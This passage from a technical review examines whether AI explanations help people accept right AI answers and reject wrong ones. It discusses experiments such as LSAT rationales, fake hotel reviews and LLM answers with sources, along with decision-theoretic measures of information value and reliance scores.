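The overall pattern is the same with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. Human-AI teams again did better than the person alone, with an average effect size of 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by an average of 0.35.

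This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over the person alone. The finding is exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and they warn that experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. They also personally checked only small samples of the agents' work. Since the baseline is the person alone, explanations could have produced this result just by getting people to follow a more accurate AI more often.

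### Rationales that helped on one task and not on another

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured a large accuracy gain from rationales written by a language model. Their study had 80 science and engineering students in four groups of 20. They gave each student ten difficult LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

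| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI-written rationales raised accuracy by 24 points, and students who saw them did significantly better than every other group. By the formula above, 16 of the 24 points came from students accepting more of the AI's right answers, and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Persuasion alone could not have produced those 8 points. Still, students with these rationales left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

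These students also beat the AI's 60%, but no group worked alone, so we can't tell whether they achieved complementary performance. The samples are small, and the evidence that students corrected more errors is less reliable than the accuracy result. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, 22.30, for both measures, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

On visual puzzles, the rationales had no such effect. Another 100 students, again in groups of 20, solved ten puzzles from the RAVEN collection, working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing panel from eight options. The AI was again right on six and wrong on four. Students working alone scored 24.6%, and the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a rationale, a heat map or a probability for each option to the AI's answer made no significant difference to the scores.

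Students were most accurate on the puzzles when they saw probabilities, at 60.5%. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for students who saw rationales. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It is also hard to interpret because the rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probabilities came from a network trained on these puzzles, and the researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition.

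A smaller experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved each visual puzzle in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing a rationale or heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy from the explanation.

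Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit LSAT questions because both consist of verbal arguments, whereas a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities also differed in quality. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to help students spot its errors. The two experiments used different models, explanations and tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered.

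It is less obvious why written explanations helped on LSAT questions in this experiment but not in the one by Bansal and colleagues. The text itself seems to matter, because Cohen and colleagues reused the earlier study's expert explanations and these did much less well than the AI's. Bansal's team had written arguments in favour of the options that the preparation book did not explain, so when the AI was wrong, a student with an expert explanation presumably read a case for a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option and how it related to the question, so students could compare the options and might notice that another one fitted better. This account is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

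### Does the judge have to be able to check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general theory of why explanations so rarely help. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct, and that describing how the AI reasoned isn't enough to do this. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation, which limits how much any explanation can help.

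For example, suppose an AI system says that 8,051 is not a prime number. If it explains that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone who can multiply can check this in a minute, even if they could never have found the factors. If it instead highlights the digits that most influenced it, the judge knows no more about whether the answer is right. Highlighting words in sentiment analysis is closer to the second case. The highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive overall, and the surest way to check is to read the review, which the judge could have done without the AI.

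The comments of Bansal's participants are consistent with this account. The researchers analysed comments from participants in the explanation groups, and only 17 of these participants (about 5%) described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. More used the highlighting to read faster.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must allow verification. They point out that a typical explanation is computed from the case and the AI's answer, so an ideal decision-maker who had both would learn nothing new from it. If explanations help real people, it must be because people don't fully use the information they have. An explanation can therefore be valuable because it directs them to evidence already in front of them.

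Guo and colleagues describe one kind of decision-maker who takes in only a blurred version of the evidence. For example, a doctor might glance at a chest X-ray and miss a faint shadow. Highlighting that part of the image adds no information to the X-ray, but it could lead her to look again and reach a better decision.

Fok and Weld could reply that the doctor has now verified the AI's diagnosis by looking at the shadow. The exam candidate's case is ambiguous in the same way. A rationale reminding her that an integral measures an area would direct her to something she already knew and also let her check the step with the sign error. In cases like these, the two accounts differ mainly in how broadly they define verification.

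They differ more clearly when a signal carries information about the AI's reliability but not about the case. Guo and colleagues give the example of a summary of the AI's accuracy that is the same for every case. If the accuracy is low, the summary could lead people to rely more on their own information, although it doesn't let them verify any particular answer. A defender of the verifiability theory could object that the summary doesn't explain an answer.

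That objection does not apply to Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, in which the AI highlights random content words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights look like explanations and improve the user's decisions, but she cannot use them to verify anything. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without helping the user verify answers, though the improvement then lasts only as long as the highlights keep differing between right and wrong answers in this way.

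The LSAT results fit both theories. A rationale that discusses every option may let students verify the AI's choice, and it may also draw their attention to parts of the question they had skimmed. Cohen and colleagues recorded which answers students chose but not how they used the rationales, so their data cannot distinguish between the theories.

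## How much is the explanation worth to an ideal decision-maker?

If people are no more accurate with an explanation than without it, their accuracy alone doesn't show why. The task may have left little room for improvement, or people may have missed something useful in the material they were given. Researchers can use decision theory to distinguish these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same material.

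### The parts of a decision problem

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues build a decision problem from five parts:

- The *states* are the possible truths. For the judge, the AI's answer is either right or wrong.
- The *actions* are her options, to accept or to reject.
- The *payoff* u(a, s) is the score for taking action a when the state is s.
- The *signal* is whatever she sees before she chooses.
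- The *joint distribution* p(v, s) gives the probability that signal v and state s occur together. It also fixes the prior, p(s), the probability of each state before any signal arrives. For the judge, this is the base rate.

The ideal decision-maker knows the joint distribution. When she sees a signal v, she uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state, p(s | v), and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average payoff over all signals is the *rational benchmark*:

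R(V) = Σ_v p(v) · max_a Σ_s p(s | v) · u(a, s)

Without a signal, she can only choose the one action that does best on average and take it every time:

R(∅) = max_a Σ_s p(s) · u(a, s)

The *value of information* is the difference, R(V) − R(∅). It can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore a signal.

### What the judge's verdicts are worth

In the invented example of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. We know only how the judge responds to explanation B, not what it contains, but that is enough for a calculation because her responses can serve as the signal. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reason in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that any information people use must eventually show up in how their decisions vary. We can therefore consider an ideal agent who sees only whether the judge accepted or rejected each answer, and who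 knows how often each verdict goes with a right answer.

With explanation B, the judge accepts 58 answers, of which 52 (90%) are right, and rejects 42, of which 28 (67%) are right. Her verdict is informative because both rates differ from the base rate of 80%.

Suppose first that each correct judgement scores 1. Without the signal, the ideal agent accepts every answer and scores 80. With the signal, she accepts the 58 answers that the judge accepted and scores 52. On the 42 that the judge rejected, she would score 28 by accepting and 14 by rejecting, so she accepts those too. Her total is still 80, so the signal is worth 0. The judge's rejection lowers the probability that an answer is right, but not below one half, so it never changes her decision.

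Now suppose that accepting a right answer pays 1, accepting a wrong one costs 4, and rejecting pays 0. Accepting everything earns 80 − 80 = 0, the same as rejecting everything. The judge's verdicts now make a difference:

| Judge's verdict with explanation B | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ideal agent's payoff from accepting | Ideal agent's payoff from rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
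| Accept | 52 | 6 | 52 − 24 = **28** | 0 |
| Reject | 28 | 14 | 28 − 56 = −28 | **0** |

The ideal agent does what the judge did and earns 28, so the signal is worth 28 per 100 answers.

With explanation A, 80% of the answers she accepts and 80% of those she rejects are right, the same as the base rate. The ideal agent learns nothing from her verdict, so the verdict is worth 0 under both payoffs and any others.

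This calculation measures how much information the judge's verdicts contain, not how good they are. If she reversed every verdict, accepting the 42 answers she now rejects and rejecting the 58 she now accepts, an ideal agent who knew this would switch them back and still earn 28. The judge would do badly, so a complete account also has to include what real people earn.

### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural value

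Guo and colleagues define three quantities. They use X for the features of a case, such as the text of a review, and A^H for the decisions people make without the explanation.

The *theoretic value of explanation* is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain by using everything in the case. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula, so the value is the same for every explanation of the same cases. Guo and colleagues argue that this is useful, because a researcher should first check that a task leaves something to gain. If the best fixed action already does nearly as well as using everything in the case, no explanation can help an ideal decision-maker much.

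The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A^H), where R(A^H) is what an ideal agent could earn from people's unaided decisions alone, as in the calculation for explanation B. The difference is the value of the information in the case that people aren't already using.

The *behavioural value* is the change in real people's average payoff when they get the explanation. It equals the accuracy gain if a correct decision has a payoff of 1 and an incorrect one 0, because the average payoff is then the share of correct decisions. In the 100-answer example, that is 12 points for A and 10 for B. But if the judge loses 4 for accepting a wrong answer, as in the second calculation, the same decisions give her a payoff of 0 when she sees the answer alone, 0 with explanation A and 28 with explanation B.

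Unlike the value of information, the behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people start out scoring lower than they would with the best fixed action, as the judge does when she scores 56 for correct judgements but could have scored 80 by accepting everything. Guo and colleagues see such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants the base rate could have improved their decisions.

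To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate R(Z), what an ideal agent could achieve with the explanation Z but not the case X. They call R(Z) − R(∅), the agent's gain over having no information, the explanation's *independent* value. They call R(X) − R(Z), the further gain from seeing the case instead, the *contextual* value. They also measure how much the agent gains from Z when it already has people's decisions A^H, which is R(A^H, Z) − R(A^H).

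One demonstration uses chest X-rays and a decision about an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the best fixed action's score. Showing similar cases had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. All the explanations fell well short of the full value, so most of the possible gain remained in the X-ray and the other features.

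An explanation's independent value can badly understate its usefulness. Suppose the task is to say whether two randomly flipped coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. Guo, Hartline and colleagues use a version of this example with random bits to show why researchers need to value signals in combination. Likewise, an explanation might be useless on its own but decisive for someone who can also see the case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that a ranking of explanations by independent value may not match how effective they are in practice.

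### Why an ideal decision-maker needs no explanation

Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues is the formal version of their point that an ideal decision-maker who has the case and the AI's answer, Ŷ, learns nothing from an explanation computed from them:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's way of comparing signals. One signal is *Blackwell more informative* than another if an ideal agent does at least as well with it in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs. Blackwell's theorem says that the first signal is at least as informative as the second if someone who has the first could produce the second from it without knowing the truth. Economists then call the second signal a *garbling* of the first. For example, anyone with a sharp photograph can make a blurred copy, so the copy can't be worth more to an ideal agent than the original.

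An agent who has the case and the AI's answer can compute the explanation, so receiving it can't improve the agent's decisions. An agent who receives the explanation can ignore it, so it can't make those decisions worse. The two benchmarks are therefore equal, which proves the proposition. By the same reasoning, the AI's answer adds nothing if the agent has every input that the model used.

The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that the explanation depends only on the case and the answer. A rationale that quotes a document the judge doesn't have would break this assumption. The system in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment could also break it, because its highlighting depends on whether the answer is correct. Random variation in an explanation doesn't affect the result as long as it is unrelated to the truth.

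The second assumption is that the agent sees all the relevant features. A doctor who has a risk score but not the patient's record could learn something from a list of the factors behind the score.

The third is that the agent knows the joint distribution and can calculate without effort, which is a very strong requirement for a problem like the exam question. The correct option follows from the question, so an agent who knew how questions and correct options go together would know every answer in the exam. A rationale would be worth nothing to her because she wouldn't need the AI.

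Real people fall short of the third assumption in different ways. Besides the person who takes in a blurred version of the evidence, Guo and colleagues consider someone who has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action. An explanation could help that person estimate how likely the AI is to be right and so decide how much weight to give its answer. They also consider someone who has no idea how the evidence or the AI's answers relate to the truth. That person has no basis for assessing an explanation, and would benefit only if it stated something directly useful, such as the probability that the answer is right. The exam candidate is close to this position on questions she can't begin to check.

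The same limitations can make extra information harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of AI help into two parts. One is the value that the AI's signal would add to the person's own information if she used both perfectly. The other is a penalty for using them imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the help makes her decisions worse.

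Their main example is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. Suppose a disease has prior odds of 1 to 9, and a test result multiplies those odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a 40% probability. An AI system then flags the disease because of the same test result. An ideal decision-maker would stay at 40%, but a doctor who counts the flag as separate evidence of equal strength would multiply by six again and get 36 to 9, or 80%.

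Amin and colleagues show that, in their model, people with this bias always benefit from AI recommendations when the overlap is low, but a weak AI makes their decisions worse when the overlap is moderate. The model doesn't cover explanations, but a rationale that restates evidence the judge has already considered seems to encourage the same mistake.

### Hotel reviews, product reviews and a model audit

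Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their three measures to two earlier experiments in which explanations had quite different effects. The more favourable result came from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The dataset contained 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by crowd workers. Lai and Tan trained a simple word-based classifier on 80% of the reviews and used the other 320 for the experiment. The classifier was right on 87% of those 320.

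Each condition had 80 crowd workers. Each worker practised on three reviews with the correct answers given, then judged 20 more and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the reviews. Other groups also saw the classifier's answer, alone or with additional material. The heat map shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, and the example-based explanation showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

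| What participants saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and AI answer | 61.9% |
| Review, AI answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, AI answer and heat map | 72.5% |
| Review, AI answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The 74.6% quoted earlier for people working with the AI on hotel reviews comes from the last group, which saw the statement about accuracy but no explanation.

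In the reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation used only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty for an explanation to add. An ideal agent who saw only the heat map or the similar reviews could have obtained 40% to 50% of the theoretic value. These explanations also provided 26% to 39% of the human-complementary value.

The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used book and beer reviews, and explanations made little difference to accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that an ideal agent who already had people's decisions would have gained almost nothing from also seeing the explanation, except with Explain-Top-1 on the book reviews. The table gives their estimates of behavioural value, which here is the change in accuracy in percentage points.

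| Explanation | Hotel reviews | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | +10 (7 to 13) | | |
| Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) | | |
| Explain-Top-1 | | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Explain-Top-2 | | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Adaptive | | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Hand-picked phrases | | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result on product reviews if used before the experiment. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that add the most to what those people already do.

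This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is limited. Guo and colleagues knew the results of both experiments when they did the analysis, and two experiments can't establish how well the measure predicts. The advice is also in some tension with Proposition 1, because if explanations help mainly by drawing attention to evidence in the case, their independent value isn't the obvious thing to predict from.

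The large behavioural value on hotel reviews could also arise simply because explanations led participants to follow the classifier more often. The classifier was far more accurate than the participants, who often ignored it. Following it on one more review in ten, chosen at random, would raise accuracy by 7.4 points on average. An explanation could produce this gain without helping anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Even a heat map of random words raised accuracy by 7 points.

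In their third demonstration, Guo and colleagues looked at an audit of a language model. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to decide, from a prompt and the model's response, which kind of comments the model had been trained on. The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable pattern in text. Guo and colleagues showed descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

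A language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of human judges, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. Its accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, but rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five. The value to an ideal agent stopped growing after three features, at which point the explanation alone provided about 96% of the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues conclude that the simulated judge failed to use much of the available information, and suggest training as a remedy. The result doesn't show that human auditors would have the same difficulty.

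The audit also raises a problem for Proposition 1. The unknown state is which model produced the text, and features taken from inside that model could help identify it even when the text doesn't. An explanation based on those features would not be a function of the input and the output alone. Explanations based on a model's internals may have the most to offer here, because they could be valuable even to an ideal decision-maker.

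### Explaining what people don't already know

A researcher who knows what information people are missing can design an explanation around it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how to identify that information, using data from an earlier experiment on deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. They were missing, among other things, flickering faces, a sign of manipulation that the AI used much more effectively.

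Guo and colleagues then tested the idea in a preregistered experiment on house prices. They recruited 421 people in the United States and showed each one 12 houses from a dataset of sales in Ames, Iowa. Participants first estimated each price from six features, including year built and living area. They then saw an AI prediction and could revise their estimate. Participants earned a larger bonus for smaller errors.

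Two of the six features were the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish. The researchers renamed these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled them so that participants would struggle to use them. One AI system used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could interpret. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first could add more to what people already knew. The researchers estimated that an ideal agent who had people's own guesses could have reduced the error by a further 4.6 percentage points with the first AI's predictions, and by 2.0 points with the second's.

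One group of participants saw no explanation. A second saw SHAP values, which give each feature's contribution to the predicted price in dollars. A third saw the SHAP values with certain features highlighted. To choose these features, Guo and colleagues adapted SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction's value *beyond people's own estimates*, which they had collected earlier from other people. Participants read on screen that the highlighted features were where the model had significant information to add.

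With the first AI, these highlights reduced participants' average error by 6.94 percentage points from their initial estimates, compared with 5.88 points for ordinary SHAP values and 5.96 for the AI's prediction with no explanation. The 95% interval for the highlights, 6.50 to 7.38, is above the intervals for the other two conditions. The highlights were a modest improvement of about one percentage point over the prediction alone, while ordinary SHAP values made no apparent difference.

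With the second AI, the highlights reduced error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across its three explanation conditions. Highlighting may therefore have been counterproductive when the AI had little to add. When the explanation conditions were combined, the difference between the two AIs was small: error fell by 6.24 points with the first and 5.96 with the second, and the intervals overlapped.

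Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they created the missing information themselves by disguising two features. Average error also doesn't show whether participants followed the AI more on the houses where it was better or just followed it more overall. But the experiment supports their approach more strongly than the two reanalyses do, because they chose the explanation and stated their prediction before collecting the results.

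### What the ideal decision-maker knows

One objection is that no real judge knows the joint distribution of signals and truth. Lai and Tan's participants saw three practice reviews, while the classifier was trained on 1,280, so it would be unreasonable to blame the participants for missing patterns they had no chance to learn.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reply that the ideal agent is a standard for interpreting behaviour, not a claim about how people think. In their example, someone reads a forecast and takes an umbrella, but the day stays dry. She may still have made the best choice given what she knew. Scoring her against the weather alone would count this as a mistake, while the ideal-agent benchmark allows for uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

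Hullman and colleagues also accept part of the objection, so they argue that researchers should call people's decisions biased only if participants had enough information for an ideal agent to find the best response. That means explaining the payoffs and giving some indication of how signals relate to the truth, for example through a set of labelled cases. The benchmark can then use whatever distribution an ideal agent would infer from those cases. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, they found that only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

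When a study does meet it, participants can fall short of the benchmark in four ways. They may start with the wrong base rate, misread the signal, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four.

This defence justifies using the benchmark as a ceiling, but it limits what we can conclude from a gap below it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated the distribution from the data, not from what participants could have learned. On the hotel reviews, the unused four-fifths of the theoretic value therefore includes things participants couldn't have known as well as things they overlooked. This objection applies less to the behavioural value, because a randomised comparison still shows what the explanation changed even if participants didn't have enough information to decide well.

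### Choosing the payoffs

Explanation B was worth 0 or 28, depending on the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. In practice, people may not know what penalty to use, and the right one can vary from case to case. For example, Guo and colleagues mention that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients.

Their answer is to calculate the value for a range of payoffs. For a choice between two actions, the relevant quantity is the threshold probability at which the best action changes. If the payoff is 1 for accepting a right answer, −c for accepting a wrong one and 0 for rejecting, an ideal agent accepts whenever the probability that the answer is right exceeds c/(1 + c). Suppose that with another explanation, C, the judge accepts 79 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The table shows the value of her verdicts to an ideal agent, per 100 answers.

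| Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Probability needed to accept | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 14 | 23 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 28 | 31 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives the same values as scoring 1 for each correct judgement. B is never worth less than A, whatever the penalty for mistakes, so it is Blackwell more informative. Neither B nor C is more informative than the other in this sense. C is worth more when the penalty is small, because the few answers that the judge rejects with it are mostly wrong. B is worth more when the penalty is large, because the answers she accepts with it are more reliable.

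Comparing two explanations at every threshold therefore gives a clear ranking only when one is at least as good as the other at all of them. Guo and colleagues also propose reporting the lowest value across all thresholds as a cautious estimate. This is zero for B, as it is for any signal that always leaves some uncertainty, because some threshold will be too extreme for the signal to change the decision. The full range of values is therefore more informative than the minimum. When each explanation is better at some thresholds, as with B and C, someone has to decide how bad a wrong acceptance would be.

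### Labels and long texts

All these calculations need cases with known answers. Guo and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where researchers can define the true state and the decision-maker is uncertain about it. That excludes the moral dilemmas for which simulatability works well. Calculating the human-complementary value also requires a record of the decisions people made without the explanation. If people might know things the dataset leaves out, Guo and colleagues recommend adding those decisions to the features when calculating the ceiling.

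The probabilities p(s | v) are also hard to estimate when the signals are long texts or images. A researcher estimates them by counting how often each signal occurs with each state, but almost every review or rationale appears only once. An ideal agent who learned from such data would treat each text as a perfect predictor of its label and would seem to score 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore *coarsen* the signals by grouping similar texts and estimating one probability for each group. They try different numbers of groups and choose the version that performs best, provided that it performs almost as well on new data as on the data used for the estimates.

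Coarsening weakens the guarantee that the benchmark is a ceiling, because a person reading the original text can notice details lost in the grouping. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that participants should see the coarsened signals too. But participants in the hotel and product experiments had read the original reviews, so people could in principle exceed the ceilings estimated in those reanalyses.

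The problem would be worse for the exam candidate's rationales. A correct derivation and one with a single wrong sign are almost identical, so a method that groups texts by similarity would probably put them together. It would then give a low estimate of how much information the rationale carries about whether the answer is right, although someone who could check the algebra would find the rationale decisive.

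Guo, Wu and colleagues instead train a predictive model to estimate the probability of each state from the signal, which avoids grouping texts. They compare linear regression, gradient boosting and neural networks to check how much the results depend on the choice of model. However, the benchmark is only as good as the model. To value a mathematical rationale properly, the model would have to find the wrong sign, and a judge with access to such a model could use it to check the answer directly.

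## Does the judge accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

Most experiments on AI advice use simpler scores than the value of information. Researchers count how often people follow the AI, and the more informative scores count this separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Following advice is generally called *reliance*. The term refers to behaviour, not attitude, so a judge can rely on a system she distrusts if she has nothing better.

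### How often the judge follows the AI

The *agreement fraction* is the share of decisions in which the judge's final answer matches the AI's. In the invented example of 100 answers, it is 60% when she sees the answers alone, 80% with explanation A and 58% with explanation B. A high agreement fraction doesn't show that the AI influenced her, because she might have given the same answers without it. Many researchers therefore ask for her answer before they show her the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which she changes her answer to the AI's.

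When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far she moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, sees the AI's estimate of 500 and settles on 450, the weight of advice is 150/200, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

None of these scores depends on the correct answer. The weight of advice is 0.75 whether the jar holds 310 chickpeas or 490. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that agreement and switching measure only reliance, not whether it was appropriate.

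### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of scores that take the correct answer into account. The judge answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = cases in which she changes to the right answer / cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right

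relative self-reliance = cases in which she keeps her right answer / cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions in this way, with these invented results:

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer every time | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 20 | 20 |
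| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer every time | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8, and her relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.4. She accepts most of the AI's corrections, but she also gives up most of her right answers when the AI contradicts them.

Someone who switched at random 80% of the time would score about 0.8 and 0.2, and the two scores add up to about 1 at any rate of random switching. This judge's scores add up to 1.2, so she is somewhat able to tell good corrections from bad ones, but that ability may not come from the explanation. She might switch whenever her first answer was a guess, and guesses are wrong more often than answers she had reasons for. To measure what the explanation added, we need to compare her results with those of people who saw the same advice without it.

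The two scores leave out the 60 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start. Both were wrong in ten of those cases. If she noticed a mistake in the AI's explanation, she might give up the wrong answer they shared, but neither score would change. On questions with more than two options, the scores also leave out cases in which she and the AI chose different wrong answers.

The exam candidate has no first answer, so researchers can't calculate either score for her unless they make her guess, and then she would be "right at first" only by luck. The right-acceptance and wrong-acceptance rates don't require a first answer. The judge in the table ends up with the AI's answer on 70 of the 75 questions the AI got right and 19 of the 25 it got wrong, so the rates are 93% and 76%.

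When researchers can calculate both reliance measures, they sometimes find a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more of the AI's good corrections (higher relative AI reliance) with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone. The 99% confidence interval for the difference is 0.3% to 32.9%. But they also gave up more of their own right answers (lower relative self-reliance) than with no explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the difference. Both intervals are wide, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

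### Explanations and sources in language-model answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the acceptance rates directly. They gave 308 people in the United States yes/no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented language model. The answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, on a different question, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not answer on their own first, and nobody told them whether Theta had been right.

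Kim and colleagues generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The last column of the table is the average of the share of right answers that participants accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Right-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
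| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only Theta's answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because each question was one that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answer was often the one a participant would have guessed anyway. The experiment didn't collect participants' own answers first, so it can't distinguish those who followed Theta from those who already agreed with it.

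Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The larger rise for right answers might suggest that judges got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues do not report the difference between the two rises as significant. When sources were already present, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7, so the larger rise was, if anything, for wrong answers.

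Participants' ratings suggest why the explanations did so little to expose errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Theta's justification 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them more confident, whether the answer was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Sources had a different effect: when added to answers without an explanation, they raised the acceptance rate for right answers by 6.2 points and lowered it for wrong answers by 10.0. The effect on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers, which a general increase in willingness to accept answers couldn't produce. Participants clicked on a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had links. The links came from the search engine Perplexity, and Kim and colleagues found that they led to real, mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer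 was wrong, so a participant who clicked could find evidence against the answer. Links to invented pages, or to pages chosen to support a wrong answer, might not help.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. This supports the idea that people who don't know an answer can still use flaws they notice in its explanation. But there were only three such questions, and because Kim and colleagues did not create the inconsistencies, those questions may also have differed from the rest in ways that made the wrong answers easier to reject.

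### Interventions that make people more cautious

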